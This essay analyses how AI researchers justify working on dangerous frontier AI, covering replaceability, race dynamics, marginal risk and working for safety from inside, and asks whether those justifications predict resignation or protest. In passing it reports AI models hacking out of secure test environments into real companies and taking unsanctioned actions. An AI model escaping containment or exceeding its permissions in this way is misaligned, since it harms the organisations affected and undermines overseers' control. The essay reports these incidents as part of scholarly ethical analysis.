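# How AI researchers justify dangerous work, and whether their justifications predict dissent

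## What counts as a justification and what counts as dissent

Many people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, perhaps one that kills everybody. Most of them keep building it. Some say that a less careful company would build it anyway, and others think they can make it safer from inside. A few object in public or resign. Physicists and biologists in twentieth-century weapons programmes faced much the same choice. Philosophers and sociologists have classified the reasons people give for questionable acts, and scholars of organizations have classified the ways people object.

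Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that the usual reply to such warnings is "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, two frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general-purpose models), and he had a different answer for each. According to Financial Express (2026), he said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend)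 and has stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Only Coxon's answer about Anthropic describes a reason. He portrays the people there as having an argument for continuing, and the people at OpenAI as not having felt they needed one.

### Dangerous work

Dangerous work is research or engineering that the person doing it or informed peers think could contribute to large-scale harm. The definition depends on beliefs, not outcomes, so it includes work that turns out to be harmless. It counts peers' beliefs because otherwise a researcher's work could fall outside the definition simply because they never thought about the harm it might do, which is roughly Coxon's complaint about OpenAI.

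The word "contribute" is deliberately loose. Hubinger says the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arising once AI systems design their own successors. On that view, a researcher who makes today's fairly harmless model train faster is doing dangerous work, because that model is a step towards superintelligence. Some safety research may also count as dangerous work if it gives a company the confidence to continue development.

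Calling work dangerous does not imply that it is wrong. Growing a lethal virus to make a vaccine is dangerous, for example, but most people are glad that virologists do it.

### Justification, excuse, rationalization and motive

The philosopher J. L. Austin, in *A Plea for Excuses* (1961), first given as a lecture in 1956, distinguished two defences against an accusation. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies some or all responsibility. In Austin's example, a person who has dropped a tea tray could justify it by saying that a row was about to break out and the crash was worth it, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

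Justifications and excuses are harder to tell apart than the tea tray example suggests. In *Excuses, Excuses*, a later reply to Austin, the philosopher Marcia Baron notes that both clear a person of blame and that scholars have struggled to agree on how they differ. Many cases in AI work are hard to classify. An engineer who says "my part was too small to matter" may mean that her part did no harm, or that it did harm but someone more senior is to blame.

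In sociology, Scott and Lyman (1968) drew the same distinction in *Accounts*, which studied the statements people make to close the gap between what they did and what others expected of them. They sorted these "accounts" into excuses and justifications. Excuses include accidents, scapegoating and "defeasibility", which covers pleas such as not having known the facts. Justifications include saying that nobody was hurt, appealing to loyalty, and pointing out that the accusers do worse. An AI researcher who answers a critic with "you use the product every day" is giving the last kind of justification. Scott and Lyman were mainly interested in what makes listeners accept an account, rather than whether it is true, and listeners can readily accept a false one.

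In "Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive" (1940), C. Wright Mills argued that stated motives are words people use when somebody questions their conduct, and that each group accepts some motives and not others. Colleagues at a trading desk may accept "I wanted to win", a reason that might appal a hospital board. Mills also observed that people often ask themselves in advance what they could say if challenged, and that the answer can deter them or make them feel free to act. A reason can therefore influence what somebody does even when it is not her actual motive.

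Mills uses "motive" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. The everyday word means whatever actually moves a person, such as belief, money, curiosity or affection for a team, even if she never puts it into words. Both senses differ from a rationalization, which is a reason a person adopts because it supports what she already wanted to do.

A researcher who trains models at a frontier AI company might say, "If I left, someone else would do the same work." This is a claim of replaceability, which holds that if one person declines the work, another will do it with much the same result.

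Suppose first that Petra means her staying makes no difference to when the model arrives, so she harms nobody by taking the job. This is a justification, because she accepts responsibility for the choice and defends it.

Now suppose the model has helped somebody cause a disaster, and Petra agrees that her team should never have trained it. If she then says the same words, they are an excuse, because she is asking people not to blame her.

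Or Petra may be rationalizing. Perhaps she took the job for the salary and the interesting problems, and came up with her justification over dinner two months later, when her brother asked how she could do such a thing. She has never checked how long her team takes to fill a post, and she would not be pleased to learn that the last vacancy stood open for a year.

In another version, she had already written her resignation letter but withdrew it when she heard that a colleague she considers reckless would take over her work. Here the belief is her motive for staying, and she would leave if it proved false.

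More than one of these readings can be true at once. A rationalization may also be a sound argument, so the fact that Petra benefits from believing hers does not refute it. One would test her argument by studying the labour market for AI researchers, and test whether she is rationalizing by finding out when the thought first came to her and what she did to check it. Two psychological processes can produce statements that sound exactly like justifications: motivated reasoning, by which people arrive at convenient beliefs, and what Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, by which people switch off their own moral standards.

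### Forms of dissent

Dissent is disagreement with one's employer or programme that the employer can know about. It includes a private objection to a manager but not complaints to a spouse.

The usual starting point is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), about how customers and members respond when a firm or an organization gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He defined loyalty as the attachment that makes people put off leaving and so gives voice time to work. He also expected exit to weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first.

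In 1974 the political philosopher Brian Barry objected that Hirschman had treated two separate choices as one: whether to leave or stay, and whether to speak or keep quiet. The distinction applies well to AI companies. Someone who objects and stays is using voice, someone who leaves because of an objection and says so is making a protest exit, and someone who leaves silently is only exiting.

Hirschman's scheme needs two additions. The first is refusal, where a person keeps the job but declines a particular task. Refusal counts as dissent only if the employer learns that the person objects to the task, so an engineer who transfers to another team without revealing the objection has not dissented.

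The other is whistleblowing. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave the standard definition in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985): current or former members of an organization disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. They class this as a kind of voice. They add that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice herself, and that merely suggesting improvements is a different form of dissidence. They note a dispute about whether a complaint inside the organization counts, but don't settle it.

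Their definition fits frontier AI rather badly. By "illegitimate" they mean beyond what members and society accept an organization doing, but training a very capable model is mostly lawful, and the companies themselves announce that it is risky. A useful definition for this field has to cover disclosures of danger as well as wrongdoing, though a disclosure must still tell the recipient something new. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so his departure was a protest exit and not obviously whistleblowing.

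### Hard cases

The most common difficulty is classifying people who leave without saying why. They may have objected strongly but kept quiet because of a contract, a visa or friends still on the team, or they may have left for an unrelated reason, such as a shorter commute. An observer should record these cases as unknown, since counting them as consent would understate dissent and counting them as protest would overstate it. Other people make a public statement when they leave but don't clearly object to their employer's work. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to write and study poetry, and published a letter that Financial Express calls cryptic, saying that the "world is in peril". His departure counts as a protest only if that warning is read as a criticism of Anthropic.

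It can be hard to tell whether signing a petition counts as dissent. In July 2026 employees of several frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, and a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan that they do not want a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A copy of the list made on 28 July has 1,134 signatures, 533 of them from Anthropic, including that of its chief executive, Dario Amodei (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*,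 2026).

An Anthropic employee who signs the statement is publicly agreeing with her own chief executive, and the demand is addressed to Washington, so it is hard to call her signature dissent. The same signature would be dissent at a company whose leaders opposed the statement. Whether something counts as dissent depends on how far it departs from what the employer has already said, and some signatories went further than the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival requires coordination to slow the race. The 267 people who signed anonymously, at least one of them from Anthropic, are harder to classify. People stay anonymous for many reasons, but some may have felt that signing was a risk even where their boss had signed.

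By the same test, a statement about danger is dissent only if the employee says that the employer should act differently. Hubinger said in public that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which at most companies would sound like dissent, but he also said that the company is trying its best. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building. When a company agrees that its work is dangerous, an employee is not dissenting just by saying so.

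A researcher may also leave for a rival company. Hirschman's typical exit was a customer taking her business to a competitor, which he thought could discipline a firm. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because, according to Financial Express, he believed in Anthropic's safety efforts. A researcher who gives that reason when she leaves makes a protest exit against the first company, but not against the work, which she continues elsewhere. If she gives it only months later, nobody could have told her apart at the time from a colleague who left for better pay. Giving up money to leave is some evidence of a researcher's motives. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, whereas someone who joins a rival often gains by it. But such a sacrifice shows only that a person is sincere, and she may still be mistaken.

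### What it would mean for a justification to predict dissent

To show that justifications predict dissent, one would have to find that, among people in similar jobs, those who gave one reason objected more often than those who gave another. A reason that nearly everyone gives is no help here. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all appear on the July list, and six weeks later one of them had resigned in protest while the other two had not. An observer could not have used their shared support for the statement to predict which one would resign.

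A justification could also predict the form that dissent takes. Someone who stays because she thinks she has influence inside the company would presumably raise her objections there. If she stays because rivals would race ahead, she would presumably address governments, which can bind all the rivals at once. The July statement fits that pattern. Its signatories say competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone, and they appeal to Washington.

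Other factors also predict dissent, so a justification is informative only if it improves predictions based on those factors. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees that asked what would most influence whether they reported wrongdoing. About 80% of respondents named the prospect that reporting would change something as one of the two most important influences, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. The first result makes the replaceability claim harder to test, because a person who believes that someone else would do her work probably also believes that objecting would achieve nothing. If she keeps quiet, it is hard to tell which belief is responsible.

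Lastly, a justification could predict when a person dissents, but only if it is conditional. A conditional justification names or implies a fact, and if that fact proved false, the person would no longer have that reason to continue. Petra's justification is conditional in the version where she tears up her letter, because she stays as long as a reckless colleague would replace her. Some conditions are much easier to check than others. "I will stay while the company keeps its promise to test models before release" is fairly easy to check. The condition in OpenAI's response to the July statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is much harder. OpenAI says that AI acceleration may at some future point be so high that the world will need to pace it, but gives no figure for "so high".

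When the condition fails and the person stays, the reason she gave may never have been her motive, she may have had a second reason all along, or she may deny that the condition has failed. An outsider can seldom tell which is true unless she stated the condition beforehand in terms that somebody else could check. The belief that Coxon attributes to Anthropic's staff, that nobody else will act responsibly, is particularly hard to check because it is a prediction about rivals, whose actions depend partly on how fast Anthropic itself is moving.

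## The argument that someone else will build it, and worse

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies tools such as ChatGPT, told The New York Times in May 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In June 2025, Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years, gave a similar reason for starting an AI company. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he would rather take part than watch.

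According to Jacob Coxon, Anthropic's staff believe that they must build the technology because nobody else will do it responsibly. They think their own part changes a great deal, whereas Hinton and Musk say that theirs changes nothing. In practice people move between these two views. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) quotes Coxon as also finding "almost resignation" among colleagues, who had accepted that the race was happening and were trying to make their own work as safe as they could.

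### If I refuse, someone else will do it

Set out in full, the weak version of the argument runs like this:

1. Somebody will develop the technology whether or not I work on it.
2. If I turn down the job, someone else will take it and do it just as fast and just as safely.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
4. So it is not wrong for me to take the job.

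Hinton called this argument an excuse, but in this form it is a justification, because it denies that the act was wrong. It removes an objection to taking the job but gives no reason to take it, so people who use it need another reason. *Making Sense of the Death Race* imagines an OpenAI researcher who thinks that the company will destroy the world with or without her, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down. Her job pays a six- or seven-figure salary. The supplement treats this reasoning as a small part of why people build AI, and gives more weight to optimism and to a culture that has got used to extreme risk.

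The philosopher Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) examines the argument using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to carry out such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that there is always another applicant for the post of hired killer or police torturer, so anyone who accepts the scientist's defence has to explain why a torturer can't use it too.

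Glover finds the argument harder to dismiss than many people would, because he thinks that acts should be judged by their consequences. He also rejects the usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on what "that" means. If every biologist worked on weapons, the result would be terrible, but if biologists took such jobs only where an equally able person would otherwise have taken them, the result would be much the same as now.

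Glover instead weighs the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research to do, whereas the other applicant, if turned down, may not care whether his next project is useful. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job while disapproving of it may come to despise himself or get into the habit of deceiving people. But Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work might still do better to accept.

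Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves, and compares them to a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying makes others less willing to buy. Refusals by AI researchers could work the same way if each made the next one easier. But Glover warns that it is hard to tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will go, so a researcher who hopes to start one is mostly guessing.

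Bernard Williams had published a similar case in 1973. George is a chemist who badly needs work, and an older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. This case is harder than Glover's because George's refusal would make things slightly worse.

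Williams thought that George would still be right to refuse. He held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do. He argued that a theory is an attack on George's integrity if it requires him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever somebody else's plans change which choice would have the best results.

Williams was less sure about a companion case. Jim, a visitor to a South American town, learns that a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but will let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams thought it was probably right to shoot, though not obviously so. An AI researcher who expects a careless rival to kill everyone will think she is in Jim's position, and that refusing would only keep her hands clean at other people's expense, which is how Glover sees many such refusals. But Jim knows what the captain will do because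 the captain has told him, while the researcher can only forecast what her rivals will do.

### Harms that many people cause together

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man shortens the victim's life, but each acts wrongly because their shots together kill him. On that view, Hinton's excuse fails even if someone else would have done the work.

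Parfit later changed his mind. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that there is never any need to appeal to what a group does. He now thought that blame depends on what each person had reason to believe. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to think he is killing someone. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each is at fault for agreeing, because that made the other's shot more likely. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later chapter by another philosopher, also rejects Parfit's original view, but argues that intentions determine whether acts in these cases are permissible or wrong.

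The remaining case is a person who is sure that others will do the harm whatever she does, and who has no agreement with them. Parfit's answer depends on whether refusing alone could make things worse. If it couldn't, and enough refusals together would make things better, he says each person should refuse as long as there is any chance that enough others will.

This is awkward for Petra, the researcher who says that someone else would do the same work if she left. If her staying makes no difference, neither does her leaving, apart from some small chance that it helps. Leaving would cost her a salary, and Parfit noted that even a small loss matters, because a refusal that nobody joins then leaves things slightly worse. But if the harm is everyone's death, even a tiny chance of preventing it can outweigh the salary. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight thousand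 lives on average. The same arithmetic would count against leaving if it had a one-in-a-million chance of putting a more reckless person in charge, so Petra has to compare two very small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

### How replaceable an AI researcher is

The premise that somebody else would do the job just as fast is easier to investigate. The last vacancy on Petra's team stayed open for a year. If hers did too, the company would lose a year of her work. When the company does fill the post, it may well hire from a competitor, which then has a vacancy of its own. The chain of vacancies ends when somebody moves into AI from another field, which brings the field back to full strength, or when a company gives up on filling a post, which leaves the field one person short.

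So the weak version is most plausible for junior engineers, who are easy to replace. It is much less plausible for people who have already trained very large models, since there are few places to learn how. High pay is some evidence that their skills are scarce, but it can mislead, because a company may pay a lot to hire a researcher from a rival even though her move adds nothing to the field as a whole.

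Even a replaceable person may affect when a system arrives. Suppose that a thousand researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by three years. That is about a day each, which sounds too small to matter. Glover responds to this kind of reasoning with a story in which a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

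A day each is only an average, though, and Parfit insisted on counting the difference each person actually makes. Losing one researcher may delay a project by less than a day if a shortage of chips is already holding it up, or by weeks if she is the only one who can rescue a failing training run. And a delay lowers the risk only if somebody uses the extra time to make the system safer or to prepare for its arrival.

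Hinton's case is different again, because he was making discoveries rather than filling a post. His excuse that somebody else would have made them may well be true, but if that person had needed another ten years, Hinton would still have brought the danger forward by a decade.

A researcher may also think that her replacement would be less careful than she is. People give this as one reason for joining a company to work on safety, but a researcher who believes it can't also say that her presence makes no difference.

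### The race argument

The strong version, or race argument, can be put as follows:

1. If we hold back, a rival will build the technology soon.
2. The rival would build it less safely than we would, or use it worse.
3. If we build it first, we can prevent most of the harm that the rival would have done.
4. Our joining the race does not add so much danger that it cancels this gain.
5. No better course, such as an agreement to slow down, is open to us.
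6. So we should build it first.

People make this argument about rival companies and about rival countries, usually with the United States as "we" and China as the rival. The national version is at least as old as the Manhattan Project, which many physicists joined because they feared a German bomb. Bengio reports that some people now argue China must not be first to reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He also says each American company claims that it alone would deploy such a system morally.

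Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, discussed why companies keep developing AI in a thread he wrote in a personal capacity after Coxon resigned. He named two causes, commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers who will abuse the technology or develop it less safely. Marks was explaining what companies do, and only the belief about rivals could also justify it. When both causes favour the same choice, as they usually do, a company's behaviour doesn't show which one is motivating it. Telling them apart would require a case in which the responsible choice was to give up revenue.

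"Abuse" and "less safely" are also separate worries. If the main danger is that people lose control of the system, a rival matters only to the extent that it is more careless. But a very careful rival could be the worst of all if the danger is that somebody uses an obedient system to dominate everyone else, because its system would do what it was told.

Bengio rejects both forms. He argues that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. This is a good reply to anyone who says the work is safe in the right hands, but it is weaker against someone who admits her own company is dangerous and thinks the others are worse. To answer her, Bengio needs to show either that the gap between developers is small or that all of them could stop. He thinks stopping is possible, and he says chief executives who say they have a choice don't act as if they do.

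*Making Sense of the Death Race* doubts that fear of China drives the people who cite it. The supplement notes that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began, and that anyone who sincerely feared both outcomes would at least suggest a treaty. This is a fair point about motives, but the reason could still be a good one even if people adopted it late.

The race argument can justify a company in building AI without justifying any particular person in working there. An employee may consistently believe that her company is much safer than its rivals and that it could easily replace her. Together, those beliefs give her no reason to stay, because the company would be just as likely to win without her.

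### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and only its safety level affects the risk. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

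A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount ε.

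- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, since the AI works with probability *s* and success is worth *e* more when it is the team's own. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, they choose complete safety. These outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone.

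With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. If the two teams with maximum enmity can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. The more capable team always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few if the other team is close behind. More competitors usually increase the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, having more teams makes it more likely that the winner is very capable and doesn't need to skip precautions.

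The model bears on the race argument mainly through enmity, *e*. A team that believes a rival would use AI badly has high enmity, and high enmity makes teams cut their precautions. The belief that persuades people to race therefore also makes the race more dangerous, even if the belief is true.

But in the model's simplest case all the teams end up equally careful, so it can't be used to judge whether an unusually careful team should enter, which is the question the race argument most depends on. The teams also can't bargain with one another, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real ones should build trust, merge or agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium. The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

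### How much extra speed cancels the gain

Suppose a rival building alone at its own pace would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and we would have a 10% chance because we are more careful. If we are certain to win the race, and winning stops the rival from building its own system, then entering the race halves the risk.

Entering also puts both sides under pressure. Say that the hurry adds *a* percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, and that our chance of winning is *q*. The total risk if we enter, in percentage points, is:

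*q*(10 + *a*) + (1 − *q*)(20 + *a*) = 20 − 10*q* + *a*

If we stay out, the risk is 20, so entering reduces it only when *a* is less than 10*q*. If we are certain to win, hurry can add up to ten points of risk before it cancels the benefit of entering, but at even odds it can add only five.

To convert this into months, we need to know how much risk each lost month adds. At even odds, the gain disappears once our entry has brought the technology forward by five months if each month adds one point of risk, or by twenty months if each adds a quarter of a point. Nobody knows the actual figure, and people may disagree about the race argument only because they assume different ones.

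The calculation favors the race argument by assuming that the rival stops if we win. Suppose the rival still builds its own system, with the same 20% risk, after we build ours with a 10% risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both systems turn out safe is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The total risk is then 28%, compared with 20% if we had stayed out, even if nobody hurried. A company that uses the race argument therefore has to explain how its system would protect the world from the next one.

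Disliking the rival's aims also changes the calculation. Suppose we think the rival's success would be worth nine-tenths as much as our own. At even odds of winning, we should then be willing to race until hurry has added about 9.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The total risk would then be about 24.5%, compared with 20% if we had stayed out. So someone who only slightly prefers her own side's victory can end up endorsing a race that makes catastrophe more likely. People elsewhere who don't mind which side wins would bear the extra risk without benefiting.

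### Whether the argument fulfils itself

If every developer believes the race argument and acts on it, there will be a race. Bradley and Saad (2025) make this objection in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, using an example about mistreatment rather than dangerous work. They imagine a company called OpenMind that mistreats Emma, a computer emulation of a human mind, and defends itself by saying that less ethical competitors would otherwise capture the market. They call this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling" because companies that act on it create the competition they fear, which would ease if they all ignored it. They concede that this objection may not be decisive, but they think the front runner has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race.

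The force of the objection depends on who is racing. Rivals will probably speed up if the leading company announces a faster schedule, but they may not notice if the seventh-largest company does. A company that enters late can truthfully say that the race had already begun, but if several companies enter one after another saying this, the field becomes more crowded.

The usual reply is that a developer who holds back alone merely lets others take the lead. Glover makes the same point about nuclear weapons: if a country disarms because it would be good for every country to do so, one that hasn't disarmed may destroy it. Parfit's draft describes the general problem. Two parties can be on what he calls a lower peak, where they would do better if both changed course but would make things worse if only one did. If AI developers are in that position, the objection shows that they are acting badly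 as a group, but not that any one of them should stop while the others carry on.

However, a company can hold back without stopping. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents of their models taking unauthorised actions. Both were reportedly still working on more powerful models, so neither had dropped out of the race. A company can also offer to slow down if others do, or ask a government to impose a slowdown on all of them. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made a weaker request, that the US government support tools for slowing AI development.

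Whether holding back is safer than racing depends on how likely it is to lead to an agreement. Suppose that if a company holds back, the risk is 5% with an agreement and 20% without one, because the rival then builds alone. Racing with an even chance of winning, and no added hurry, carries a 15% risk. Holding back is then safer if the chance of an agreement is better than one in three. If hurry adds two percentage points to the risk of racing, the chance only has to be better than one in five. A supporter of the race argument could answer that only a company at the frontier has anything to bargain with, so holding back would make an agreement less likely.

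The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, according to openparliament.ca, that company leaders are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally don't believe it is possible. Bengio offers a precedent for their pessimism in the United States' 1946 proposal to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would step out of the race first. Bengio still thinks the companies have a choice, so he and the leaders Krueger describes could agree that the race is dangerous and disagree mainly about the odds of ending it.

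### The dispute over marginal risk

People who work on AI policy sometimes put the same question in terms of marginal risk, meaning how much danger one more company adds when others are already building dangerous systems.

Critics reply that nobody would accept this standard elsewhere. If a virus laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, its director could hardly justify her conduct by pointing to a second laboratory that was just as careless.

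A company's marginal risk can also fall as the total risk rises, so each company can truthfully report a smaller figure in a far more dangerous world. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 27%, and removing any one company would lower it by about eight points. If each company's chance is instead 80%, the total is over 99%, but removing one company lowers it by only about three points, because the other two would very probably cause a catastrophe anyway. If the companies all rely on the same flawed method, so that their systems fail together or not at all, each company's marginal risk is close to zero.

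Critics also worry that small risks add up. A company can keep the marginal risk of each release low by releasing more often. And if ten companies each add one percentage point of risk in a month, together they add nearly ten.

Defenders say that this misdescribes why people work at these companies, because most employees believe their work lowers the overall risk rather than adding slightly to it. Defenders can also appeal to Parfit's later view that each of us should ask what difference our own act makes, since nobody can choose for others.

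I think much of this dispute is really about who is deciding.

A single company can change only its own conduct, so it is right to use marginal risk, provided it counts its influence on its rivals. A government can restrain all three companies at once, so it should look at the total risk. A company that cites its low marginal risk to a legislature is therefore offering a figure the legislature doesn't need.

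### What would defeat each version

The weak version fails for a particular person if her departure would slow the work down and other people would use the extra time well. It also fails if her refusal has a realistic chance of persuading enough colleagues to make a difference. It may therefore fail for one member of a team but hold for another. Much of the evidence is about hiring and delays, such as how long similar vacancies last, where new hires come from, and whether projects slipped after earlier departures. A company's managers could find out most of this in an afternoon, but outsiders have to rely on job advertisements and rumour.

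The company form of the race argument fails if the company's rivals are not more dangerous than it is. Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that they are. Marks wrote that AI systems from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, and Nolan reports that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unsanctioned actions. A company that claims to be much safer than its rivals should be able to point to a better record, though these incidents don't prove that the two companies are equally careful. The argument also fails if the company's entry sped up the field so much that the harm outweighed the benefit of its greater care, or if its system would do nothing to stop a rival from building another.

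The national form of the argument fails if China would accept limits that the United States could verify in return for the United States slowing down too. It is also much weaker if the main danger is loss of control and Chinese developers are about as careful as American ones, since an uncontrolled system would threaten both countries whoever built it.

Both forms of the argument stop being reasons to go faster once the leader is far enough ahead. Someone who races only to keep a worse rival from winning should want to use a comfortable lead to take precautions. A company that has such a lead and keeps accelerating needs some other justification.

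## The argument that one can do more good from inside

An employee can think that nobody should be building superintelligence yet and still think she should work for a company that is trying to build it. Her reason is usually that she can do more to reduce the danger there than anywhere else. She says that insiders have information, resources and influence that outsiders lack, and that she will use hers to make AI safer. She expects this to outweigh whatever her labour and reputation add to the project.

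Even if she does more good than harm inside the company, she might do more good still at a government institute or in a campaign for a treaty. So the argument also needs the premise that she would do less good in the best job she could get outside.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is probably the fullest public statement of the argument. Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent nearly seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. He was joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave.

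Much of Carlsmith's post reads like a case against Anthropic. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks the company could play an important part in that. He says that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. In his view, the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk, so the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will do it anyway.

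He is joining because he thinks he is unusually well suited to the job and wants to see firsthand how companies make the decisions he has been writing about from outside. He also expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study its own models for signs of danger, publish what it finds, set industry standards and argue for regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is more likely than most to do so. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic.

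Carlsmith himself raises several problems with this argument. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore the document he is helping to write. Imagining the field without Anthropic can mislead, because its staff would all be doing other work, perhaps more useful work. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. This last problem is the most damaging, because some of the good actions he lists, such as calling for a pause or switching to safety research at the critical moment, would be most important when they would also hurt the business most.

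His decision doesn't depend on the company being good overall, though. He grants that, to a first approximation, employees strengthen whatever their organization is doing, but he thinks a particular job can be an exception. He knows people doing valuable safety work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" that reached the opposite conclusion. Another answered that Carlsmith just disagreed about how strong the objections were. The second reader seems to be right, because most of Carlsmith's concessions are about the company or the industry, and his own job could do some good even if all of them are true.

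The first reader also objected, more persuasively, that Carlsmith could have worked towards an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that, so readers can't examine this premise of his argument as they can the others.

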